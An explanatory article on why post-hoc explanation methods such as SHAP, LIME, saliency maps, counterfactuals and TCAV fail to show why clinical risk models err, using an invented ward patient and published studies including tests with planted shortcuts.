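# Explaining the errors of predictive models in medicine and other high-stakes settings

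## Prediction errors and methods for explaining predictions

Hospitals, banks and other organisations use machine-learning models to estimate how likely an event is, such as a patient deteriorating or a borrower defaulting. Many of these models combine their inputs in such complex ways that nobody can tell from the model itself why it made a prediction. Researchers have therefore developed methods for producing post-hoc explanations, which explain a trained model's output after the model has produced it. Most of these address why the model gave that output. An error explanation instead accounts for the difference between a prediction and what actually happened.

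A hypothetical 68-year-old man is on a general ward with a chest infection. At 2 p.m., a model estimates his risk of needing intensive care within 24 hours at 12%. The hospital's alarm threshold is 30%, so no alarm sounds. At 8 a.m. the next day, his oxygen levels drop sharply and staff move him to intensive care. A doctor reviewing the case opens the explanation stored with the score, displayed as bars pointing right (higher risk) or left (lower risk).

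| Input | Value at 2 p.m. | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: average risk on the ward | | 4 |
| Respiratory rate | 24 breaths a minute | +6 |
| Oxygen saturation | 93% | +4 |
| Age | 68 | +2 |
| Lactate (a blood test) | no result on file | −2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 128 | −1 |
| Heart rate | 84 | −1 |
| Predicted risk | | 12 |

The numbers are made up, but the inputs are ordinary. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a ward model cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Its most important variables were respiratory rate, delivered oxygen, blood pressure and heart rate.

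The bars show the doctor that fast breathing and low oxygen raised the estimate and that the absent lactate result lowered it. The lactate bar might make her suspicious. Staff tend to order that test only for patients who are already deteriorating, as Churpek and colleagues note, so a model could come to associate an absent result with lower risk. But the bars add up to the 12% estimate and don't reflect the 30% threshold or the next morning's admission. They would look the same if the man had gone home well. The absent test may have caused the miss, a nurse may have miscounted his breathing, or he may simply have been one of the roughly one in eight such patients who get worse.

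### What counts as an error

The 12% is a risk score. The threshold turns it into a decision, and the label, meaning the recorded outcome, settles afterwards whether that decision was right. Suppose the hospital scores 1,000 patients once each and 40 of them go to intensive care:

| | Went to intensive care | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 30% or more (alarm) | 18 true positives | 27 false positives |
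| Score below 30% (no alarm) | 22 false negatives | 933 true negatives |

The invented patient is one of the model's 22 false negatives. The model catches 18 of the 40 admissions, a sensitivity of 45%, and 18 of its 45 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of 40%. Real models err at least as often. In records from 21 hospitals, eCARTv5 had a sensitivity of 51.8% and a positive predictive value of 9.0% at its lower alarm threshold, and 38.6% and 14.2% at its higher one. These percentages count individual scores rather than patients, but both kinds of error are common on hospital wards by either count.

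*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that where to set the threshold is a medical question. The expected benefit and harm of intervening at a risk *t* are equal when *t*/(1 − *t*) equals the harm of a needless intervention divided by the benefit of a justified one. The paper's example is a model for ovarian tumours with a commonly recommended threshold of 10%, at which surgeons accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each one that removes a cancer. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40% for the same model. On the invented ward, a threshold of 30% implies that the benefit of a justified alarm is 7/3 times the harm of a needless one. If the hospital had chosen 10%, the same score of 12% would have set off the alarm and the case would have counted as a true positive.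 The choice of threshold, which is not part of the model, can therefore partly explain a false negative.

The label needs the same scrutiny. Churpek and colleagues define deterioration as a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. The invented patient was transferred 18 hours after his two o'clock score, so that score counts as a miss. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* counts a missed deterioration as a false negative only if it occurs within 12 hours, so under its rule the same score is not an error. Transfers also depend on staff, who may delay one because no intensive care bed is free, and the record then makes the patient look healthier than he is.

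Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The most relevant form here, which *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* calls moderate calibration, requires that 12 out of every 100 patients with a score of 12% go on to intensive care. With a threshold of 30%, all 12 are false negatives, even though the model is well calibrated. Nobody can judge calibration from one patient. A model can also rank patients well without being well calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave the area under the ROC curve, the usual measure of ranking, at 0.91, but would put even women at extremely high risk below the surgical threshold.

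Loss measures how far a prediction is from its label. If the label is 1 for admission and 0 for no admission, the squared loss for the invented patient is (0.12 − 1)², or about 0.77. Had he stayed on the ward, it would have been 0.12², or about 0.014. If 12% was his true risk given all the information the model had, the expected loss is 0.12 × 0.77 + 0.88 × 0.014, or about 0.106. No other prediction would have had a lower expected loss, so this amount is irreducible error. Even the best possible model can therefore have a large loss on one case, which makes errors harder to explain because sometimes there may be no fault to find.

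### What the main methods take in and return

SHAP, the method behind the bars, is now close to a default in work on deterioration, where explanation "has converged on SHAP" according to *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*. It takes in a trained model, one case and some reference data, and returns one number per feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint result among players. The contribution of feature *i* is

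$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that excludes feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in this average when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which the features in *S*, and no others, come before *i*.

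A simplified model with two inputs, respiratory rate and oxygen saturation, shows how SHAP values are calculated. With neither input, the model predicts the ward average of 4%. It predicts 8% with respiratory rate alone, 6% with oxygen saturation alone, and 12% with both. Respiratory rate adds 4 percentage points if it comes first (from 4% to 8%) and 6 if it comes second (from 6% to 12%), so its SHAP value is the average, 5. Oxygen saturation adds 2 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 3. Added to the starting 4%, the two values give the full prediction of 12%. Together the inputs add 8 points, 2 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and SHAP splits those 2 points equally between them.

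The number of groups grows very quickly as features are added. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found an exact shortcut for models built from decision trees, the usual kind for tables of patient data. Their software can also attribute the loss instead of the prediction, but this requires the label, which the ordinary display does not need. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* gives a real example of the ordinary display for an intensive-care patient with a predicted mortality of 0.84, in which the ratio of two blood proteins, CRP and albumin, contributed +0.31.

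The lengths of the bars depend on the reference data. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the reference average. Suppose each extra breath a minute adds one point of risk. The patient's rate of 24 then contributes +6 when compared with the ward average of 18, but −2 when compared with the average of 26 among other patients with chest infections. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that such choices change the results substantially. In a diabetes model that did not use seven of its ten inputs, one version of the calculation still gave unused inputs non-zero contributions. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) also cautions that SHAP values describe contributions to the prediction and are not evidence of cause,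 so the +6 does not mean that slowing the man's breathing would have made him safer.

LIME produces a similar list of weights by running the model on altered copies of the case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the procedure, which makes thousands of copies, each with some components removed, and fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for them. The copies closest to the original case get the most weight in the fit, and LIME returns the few components that matter most. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu. LIME shows that sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor can then decide whether to trust the diagnosis. The linear model is fitted only to the complex model's outputs, not to the patient's true condition. Lundberg and Lee later proved that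 one particular way of weighting the copies makes this regression return Shapley values.

The saliency map is the classic tool for explaining image predictions. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes how fast a network's score for a class such as "dog" would change with a small change in each pixel of an image. This takes one backward pass through the network. The resulting map is the same size as the image and is bright where the score is sensitive. In its original form, the map shows the size of the effect but not its sign, so a bright patch on a chest X-ray could be raising or lowering the score for pneumonia.

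Counterfactual explanations describe a different input instead of scoring the actual one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for a case *x′* that gives a chosen output *y′* while staying as close as possible to the real case *x*. The search minimises λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*), where *f* is the model, *d* measures distance, and λ rises until the output is near enough to the target. From a diabetes model they found, for example, that a patient's score would have been 0.51 if their two-hour insulin level had been 154.3. For the ward patient, the explanation might be that a respiratory rate of 33, all else equal, would have brought the score to 30%. The user chooses the target output, so this method also needs no label. The results depend a good deal on how distance is defined and which cases are treated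 as possible. For example, on law-school data, the first version of the search changed a student's race, coded 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −0.4.

Doctors seldom reason with pixels or single measurements. Concept-based methods explain predictions using concepts the user chooses. In one such method, TCAV, described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the user collects example images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity they cause in one layer of the network, which yields a direction in that layer that represents the concept. TCAV then reports the share of images in a class, such as zebras, whose score would rise with a small step in that direction. Random images also yield a direction, so the procedure repeats the training, typically 500 times,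 and discards concepts whose results are inconsistent across runs.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often put grade 1 cases in grade 2. They found that a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade strongly influenced how the model handled grade 1. The doctor they consulted wanted to tell the model to give this aneurysm less weight. This comes closer to explaining an error than anything above, but it concerns a whole class of images, and they did not test whether the correction would have removed the errors. They also compared TCAV with saliency maps, using networks that could rely on either a picture or a caption printed on it. Fifty people looking at saliency maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

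The last kind of explanation relates a prediction to the training data. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimate, without retraining the model, how the loss on one case would change if a given training example counted for slightly more or less. They then rank the training examples from most helpful to most harmful. To test the method, they introduced a fault into a model of hospital readmission by removing 20 of the 24 young children from the training data, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one such child, picked at random, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example.

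The calculation starts from the loss, so it requires the true outcome of the case being explained. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) avoids this requirement by using the model's own prediction instead of the label. The ranking then shows which examples support the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

### Who wants the explanation, and who has the label

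*Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) includes developers, clinicians and patients among the people explanations should serve. When a model makes an error, these groups want different things and have different information.

A developer repairing the model has labels for many patients. She can collect all 22 false negatives, compute the loss on each and look for what they have in common. A single chance error hardly matters to her, because she is looking for a recurring cause that she can fix in the data or the model.

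The clinician at two in the afternoon has the score and the bars but no label, so he cannot ask why the prediction is wrong. He can only ask whether predictions like this one tend to be wrong, and examining the patient may help, since he may notice that the man looks worse than his numbers. Mesinovic and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where the disease is usually already present and a biopsy or second scan may supply the label before the decision is made, from risk prediction, where the outcome lies in the future and no test can reveal it. The clinician's response can also change that outcome. If an alarm leads to treatment that keeps a patient out of intensive care, the prediction will be recorded as a false positive.

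A hospital investigator or patient examines the case afterwards, with the label for that case but often without the training data or access to the model. Wachter and colleagues say an explanation should help a person affected by a decision understand it, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. The third aim is more useful to a loan applicant than to a patient already in intensive care. In their example, an applicant is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. She may well believe the refusal was a mistake, but neither she nor the bank will ever have the label that could settle it, because she has no loan to repay.

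## Why standard explanations do not show what went wrong

### The missing label

Suppose a second man on the same ward is also 68, has the same vital signs as the patient the model missed, and has no lactate result either. The model also gives him a 12% risk, with bars of the same lengths. He recovers and goes home, so the model was right not to raise an alarm for him, but its explanation is identical to the one for the patient it missed.

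A more accurate explanation method would not help. SHAP and LIME compute their results from the model, the patient's inputs and reference data or altered copies of those inputs. They don't use the label, so patients with the same inputs get the same explanation whatever happens to them later (apart from random variation in LIME's sampling). Whether a prediction is an error depends on the label, so nobody can use the bars to tell the two men apart. If 12 of every 100 patients with these inputs go to intensive care, a reader's best guess is that the model was right about all 100, which is wrong for exactly the 12 patients the model missed.

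Adding up the bars leads to the same conclusion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as splitting a single prediction into contributions from its features. For the missed patient, these contributions add up to 8 percentage points, the difference between the ward average of 4% and his score of 12%. No bar represents the remaining 88 points between his score and the actual outcome, which counts as 100%.

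A doctor who knows the outcome might still look for the error among the bars that point left. The missing lactate result, the blood pressure and the heart rate together lowered the score by 4 points. Without those contributions, the score would have been 16%, still far below the 30% threshold. Any fault must therefore lie mostly elsewhere, perhaps in a warning sign that the model underweighted or never received.

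Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*, make the role of the label explicit. They show that 26 methods, including SHAP and LIME, all work by withholding features and recording how some quantity changes. Let *F*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>) be the model's output when it has only the features in group *S*. For most methods, the quantity is this output:

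$$u_x(S) = F(x_S)$$

A method that explains the loss on a single case uses a different quantity:

$$v_{xy}(S) = -\ell\bigl(F(x_S),\, y\bigr)$$

Here *y* is the label and ℓ is the loss. The minus sign makes higher values mean a better prediction. Their overview lists 29 methods, counting variants. Sixteen explain the prediction for one case, and only two, LossSHAP and CXPlain, use the label to explain the loss on one case. Seven others use labels but average the loss over a whole dataset. They measure how useful a feature is in general, which is little help with one patient.

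The same bar can show an input that improved a prediction or one that made it worse, depending on the label. Together, the inputs raised both men's estimates from 4% to 12%. This reduced the squared loss from 0.92 to 0.77 for the man who went to intensive care, but increased it from 0.002 to 0.014 for the man who went home. Fast breathing added 6 percentage points to both estimates, so it made the first man's prediction more accurate and the second man's less accurate.

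The same error can also have several explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models of different types can have different SHAP values even when they make the same predictions. It traces the difference to how each type of model represents the contributions of features, not to noise. Two such models would miss the same patients, but an investigator could get a different explanation depending on which model the hospital used.

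The points above concern patients with the same inputs. Across patients with different inputs, explanations can correlate with error, because some kinds of case are harder than others. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) tests this on images, where each explanation is a set of pixels sufficient to guarantee the network's answer. It uses 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions from each of two collections, one of handwritten digits and one of traffic signs. The number of pixels in the explanation helped to distinguish correct from incorrect predictions, about as well as the network's own confidence did.

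The error detector still needed labels, however. The researchers trained a classifier on explanation size and confidence in 700 of the cases, using labels that showed which predictions were wrong, and kept 300 for testing. Half of the test predictions were errors, a far higher share than a usable model would produce. A digit can also nearly always be identified from its picture, whereas the two men on the ward had the same inputs and different outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) applies a related idea to whole populations. It uses the distribution of Shapley values to monitor a model whose new cases have no labels yet. A change in that distribution can be a reason to check the model, but it doesn't identify which patients the model got wrong.

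### Why this output rather than the true one?

Work in philosophy and psychology helps to describe what standard explanations lack. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, points out that many "why this?" questions mean "why this rather than that?", and that the answer depends on the alternative. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than last year. If other countries had the same drought, it doesn't explain why the famine is in India rather than elsewhere, but a lack of food reserves might. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) summarises a similar view from the psychologist Denis Hilton, that people explain an event by saying why it happened in one case and not in a contrasting one. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds that people often leave the contrasting case unstated, although it determines which answers are relevant.

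SHAP has a built-in contrast. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show that its values explain why the model's output is *f*(*x*) rather than its average output, E(*f*(*x*)). On the ward, this means explaining why the prediction is 12% rather than 4%. Kumar and colleagues object that the average may not be an output anyone expected, or even one that any real case receives. A ward average of 4% could come from many patients near 1% and a few near 50%, and no doctor looking at an elderly man with a chest infection would have taken 4% as the natural starting point.

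The doctor reviewing the missed case instead wants to know why the model gave 12% rather than a score high enough to trigger the alarm. A counterfactual explanation comes closer to answering this, because the user chooses the target output. But to choose the right target, the user must know what the output should have been. At two in the afternoon, "why 12% rather than 30%?" and "why 12% rather than 1%?" were equally reasonable questions, and nothing in the model favoured either one. The first became a question about an error only after the transfer the next morning.

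Predictions can be judged against standards other than the eventual outcome. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, complains that post-hoc methods identify influential inputs without showing whether a prediction agrees with domain knowledge or can be defended by any explicit standard. For large language models, Leonelli proposes that experts write that knowledge down in advance as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, and check the model's readings of a case against it. This would supply a standard before anyone knows the outcome, but a prediction could meet it and still not match the outcome. A risk of 12% for the man on the ward might agree with accepted medicine even though he went to intensive care.

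Lipton also discusses contrasts between two real cases, such as Smith, who has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones, who does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the difference only if Jones didn't have it too. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, quotes Lipton's rule, the Difference Condition: to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events leading up to Q's not happening. In Lipton's view, people really want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed well, but nobody can observe that, so they compare him with Jones instead.

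An investigator can do the same with errors by comparing a patient the model missed with a similar patient it caught. If both had fast breathing and low oxygen but only the second had a lactate result, the missing test is a candidate explanation, while the fast breathing is not. Lipton concedes that two real cases rarely have only one difference, and that several differences may work against each other. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), which translates his condition into formal logic, also finds that listing differences may not be enough, and adds requirements about what the two cases have in common. This is a reason to choose the comparison patient carefully, and the investigator again needs both patients' labels.

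Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, used this reasoning to test LIME. They argued that if LIME's explanations accounted for errors, the features it picks out for bad predictions should differ from those for good ones. Their model forecast the monthly sales of stores owned by the Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize from 45 features, such as advertising costs and floor area. It was accurate overall, with an *R*² of 0.96. They called an error large if it exceeded the upper quartile of all errors by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, and 4% of predictions had errors this large. They then ran LIME on the 12,239 test cases and recorded the five most important features for each.

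| Feature in LIME's top five | Large errors | Reasonable predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising costs | 18.8% | 18.7% |
| Total contract hours | 17.5% | 17.9% |
| Number of transactions | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Floor surface | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| Total headcount | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Month | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| Mean staff tenure | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Earnings index | 3.3% | 3.1% |

The largest gap between the table's two columns is 1.5 percentage points, for the month. The figures are probably shares of all top-five places, which would put advertising costs in the top five for about 94% of cases in both groups. The paper describes them as shares of cases, which would put advertising costs in the top five for 18.8% of large errors. But with five features per case, shares of cases should add up to 500% over all features, and each column adds up to about 95%. The two columns are nearly the same under either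 reading.

The table counts only which features LIME selected, not their weights, so the weights could still differ. Lucic and colleagues also had a more practical reason for giving up on LIME. When they tried out questions about errors on Ahold Delhaize staff who had been given LIME explanations, the staff couldn't make sense of the questions. The researchers instead built a method that searches for input values that would have brought the forecast close to actual sales.

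### Errors with no fault behind them

Comparing missed patients with caught ones assumes that something made the difference, but sometimes nothing in the model's inputs did. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of needing intensive care, and the model predicts exactly 10% for each. About 100 will need intensive care, give or take about 20 by chance. With an alarm threshold of 30%, all the patients who need intensive care are false negatives. No threshold eliminates the errors, because lowering it to 10% would turn those patients into true positives but the other 900 or so into false positives.

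A hospital that reviewed the 100 missed cases would probably still find plausible reasons for them, such as fast breathing or hours without a blood test. The files of the 900 patients who recovered would contain the same details, but hospitals don't usually review those.

Such errors are irreducible only as long as the model's inputs stay the same. Suppose a new blood test divides the 1,000 patients into 200 with a 40% risk of admission and 800 with a 2.5% risk. A model that used the test would flag the 200, catching about 80 of the 100 admissions and raising about 120 false alarms. It would still miss the other 20 admissions. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, list missing features like this test among the flaws in clinical data that can make results wrong, along with recording errors and inputs that depend on one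 another.

A well-calibrated model can still make errors because of a fault that could be repaired. Suppose the test result had been among the inputs all along and the model had ignored it. Its score of 10% for all 1,000 patients would still be well calibrated, since 100 of them went to intensive care, but 80 of the 100 misses would have a cause that a developer could repair. The explanation for one patient can't distinguish the two situations. That requires checking, over many patients with known outcomes, whether the available inputs can separate those who deteriorate from those who don't.

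INVASE, one of the methods in the overview by Covert and colleagues, does allow for chance. It averages the loss over the outcomes that patients with the same inputs could have, weighted by their probability, so it picks out features that predict what could have happened. This is a fair way to judge a risk estimate, but it does not answer the question about the man who did go to intensive care.

### Tests that leave out wrong predictions

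Many evaluations of explanations leave out the cases where the model is wrong. Brankovic and colleagues examined a model that predicts whether an adult ward patient in an Australian hospital will trigger a "red flag" alert within eight hours. The hospital's system records which measurement triggers each alert. Such records are rare in this field, and they allowed the researchers to check how often the most important feature in the explanation corresponded to the measurement that later triggered the alert.

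| Model and explanation method | Match with the recorded trigger |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% |

Deep Taylor decomposition is an attribution method designed for neural networks. Part of the mismatch came from administrative features such as length of stay. These features can't trigger an alert, but they ranked first in 37% of the SHAP explanations for the boosted trees. Without such cases, the match rose to between 75% and 80% for all three combinations.

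They made this comparison only for alerts that the models had correctly predicted, although their analysis of feature importance across the whole group used every patient. They had to exclude false positives, because an alert that never happened has no trigger. But they could have included missed alerts, which do have triggers, and this could have shown whether the explanation gave too little weight to the measurement that triggered the alert or left it out of the top features altogether. The figures therefore cover only explanations of correct predictions, and a clinician using the model cannot know in advance which predictions are correct.

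Studies of heat maps in image recognition often seem to leave the network's errors unexplained. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes that earlier studies often considered only correctly predicted images, or explained the score for the true class instead of the class the network chose. One reason is that researchers often judge a heat map by whether it covers the object in the picture. If the network has recognised the wrong object, an accurate heat map may cover the wrong thing and be rated poorly. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, reports the criticism that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy rather than the explanation's faithfulness to the model.

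It is harder to say how common the practice is in medicine, because reviews tend to record how researchers tested explanations but not which predictions they tested them on. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* covers 61 studies, of which 27 assessed explanations qualitatively, the most common approach, and eight evaluated them quantitatively. In 33 of the 61, clinicians did not formally review the explanations. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covers 169 studies, only 16 of which reported any explanation method, mostly without clinical validation. Since so few studies test explanations formally, even fewer probably test them on wrong predictions.

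One exception is *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), which tests a method that explains image classifications in short phrases, using 100 misclassified images for each model. In one image, the model misclassified a jay as a little blue heron. Competing methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion", which would suit almost any bird, while the new method produced "wetland habitat". Most of the heron pictures in the training data showed wetlands, so the background was a likely reason for the mistake. The phrase alone would not have shown this, because the researchers also had to know that the bird was a jay and what the training pictures of herons looked like.

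*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) also evaluates explanations of wrong predictions. In one of its tasks, people see only the pieces of text that an explanation method has marked as evidence, and guess which class the document belongs to. When the model was wrong, the method scores well if people choose the same wrong class as the model. This is a sensible way to measure how well an explanation justifies the model's decision, but it means that a method can score highly by making wrong answers convincing rather than by exposing them as errors.

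### When an explanation looks wrong to an expert

Ordinary explanations can still help catch errors, because the person reading them may know things that the model doesn't. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* describes a network that classified a tiger shark as a hammerhead. The heat map highlighted only the shark's tail, whereas for a correctly classified tiger shark it covered the whole body. A user would have reason to doubt the prediction, and might guess that the two species have similar tails. Likewise, a doctor could doubt a pneumonia score that was based on a corner of the X-ray outside the lungs.

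Still, anyone who knows sharks can see from the photograph that it isn't a hammerhead, with or without the heat map, and so can supply the missing label. Nobody on the ward could do this, because the outcome was still in the future. The doctor would have to judge whether the reasons for the score were sensible, but a prediction can be wrong even when the reasons for it are sensible. The patient's fast breathing and low oxygen, for example, were good grounds for a raised score.

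How strongly an odd explanation suggests an error depends on how often correct predictions have odd explanations too. Suppose that, among the 955 patients for whom the invented model sounds no alarm, explanations look odd to doctors for half of the 22 who deteriorate and a tenth of the 933 who don't. Doctors would then see about 104 odd explanations, 11 of them for patients who go on to deteriorate. Re-examining all 104 patients might well be worthwhile, but the other 11 missed patients would have explanations that looked fine. Results from Brankovic and colleagues suggest that the share of correct predictions with odd explanations may be higher than a tenth. Between 27% and 52% of their explanations for correctly predicted alerts did not match the recorded trigger, although a doctor who saw such an explanation before the trigger occurred might not have found it odd.

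The expert also has to understand what the explanation represents. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. The expert must also be willing to count an odd explanation against the model. In another study they describe, managers at a company declared a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuition. When some features looked counterintuitive, a data scientist reminded them that such models don't process data as people do, and the mismatch wasn't counted against the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) similarly warns that an explanation can be persuasive while providing little evidence that the prediction is dependable. Experiments have to test whether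 explanations actually help clinicians notice errors, and Kumar and colleagues cite one user test of SHAP that found no evidence of this.

Brankovic and colleagues suggest that clinicians use explanations differently depending on what they already know. A clinician who knows little about a patient may benefit from an explanation even if it is right only half the time. A clinician who is confident of the diagnosis should consider a conflicting explanation as they would an alternative diagnosis. But the clinician who knows little is also the least able to recognise a bad explanation.

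In the ward example, a doctor who distrusted the lactate bar could order the missing test. The result might be normal even though the man needed watching, but she would still learn something about him that was not in the model's inputs.

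## Whether explanations reveal a fault that nobody suspects

A model can make correct predictions for a bad reason. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the machine prints a small tag on every image. A pneumonia model trained there could learn to rely on the tag instead of the lungs. Most of its predictions would be correct until the hospital replaced the machine, and then it would miss many of the sickest patients. An explanation of a correct prediction might reveal this shortcut before it causes any errors, and a reviewer could recognize it without knowing the patient's outcome.

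Shortcuts like this occur in practice. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) describe an intensive-care model in which a priest's visit strongly predicted that a patient would soon die. If visiting habits changed, the model could wrongly predict who was likely to survive. Ordinary testing tends to miss such faults. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test data often contain the same shortcut as the training data, so accuracy stays high until the model is used elsewhere.

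Explanations have exposed some shortcuts. Abgrall and colleagues cite researchers who used saliency maps, among other methods, to show that COVID-19 models relied on features such as the letter "R" that marks the right side of an X-ray. *RoentMod* (2025) mentions similar successes with visible shortcuts, but adds that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand. Reports of successes also leave out the shortcuts that explanations failed to reveal. To measure how often explanations miss a shortcut, experimenters need models with shortcuts that they know about but the users don't.

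### A test with planted shortcuts

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on hand X-rays labelled with one of five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded 0 to 4 for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only. In the hand X-rays, for example, a tag reading "MGH" appeared only on images of children before puberty.

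They then checked that each model had learned the shortcut. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model didn't already put in the associated class, added the signal, and measured the share that moved to that class. They called this share the "spurious score". If adding the tag to 100 such hand X-rays made the model call 90 of them pre-puberty, the score would be 0.90. A model counted as a shortcut model if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

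Three measures compare explanations from the two groups of models:

- Known-signal detection is the similarity between a shortcut model's explanation of an image with the signal and an ideal explanation that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern is the similarity between a shortcut model's explanation and a sound model's explanation when the images lack the signal. A high value is bad, because nothing in the explanation would alert a user who had never seen the signal.
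- False alarm is the similarity between a sound model's explanation and a shortcut model's explanation when the images contain the signal. A high value is bad, because the sound model would look faulty. A variant compares the sound model's explanation with the ideal one.

For heat maps, the similarity is an index of how alike two images look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested the basic saliency map, here called the gradient, and three variants of it. SmoothGrad averages the map over noisy copies of the image, integrated gradients adds up the maps between a blank image and the real one, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

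| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
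| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they did poorly on the blur, where known-signal detection was at most 0.35 in all three collections. They also highlighted the tag when the model didn't rely on it. Guided backpropagation was the best at marking a tag the model relied on, but it was also the most likely to mark a tag the model didn't use.

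The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag, but three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the maps from shortcut models and sound models did look different. Still, an engineer with only one model has no sound version to compare it with. The measure also can't show how much of the difference comes from the shortcut, because it doesn't compare two sound models trained separately, and their maps might differ too.

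They also tested the concept-based method TCAV. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist. When they added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected that the model relied on it, but it did poorly on the blur even when the blur was added. When they used only the ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference between shortcut models and sound ones. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it can detect reliance on the tag only if the user thinks to include the tag as a concept. Another method they tried finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

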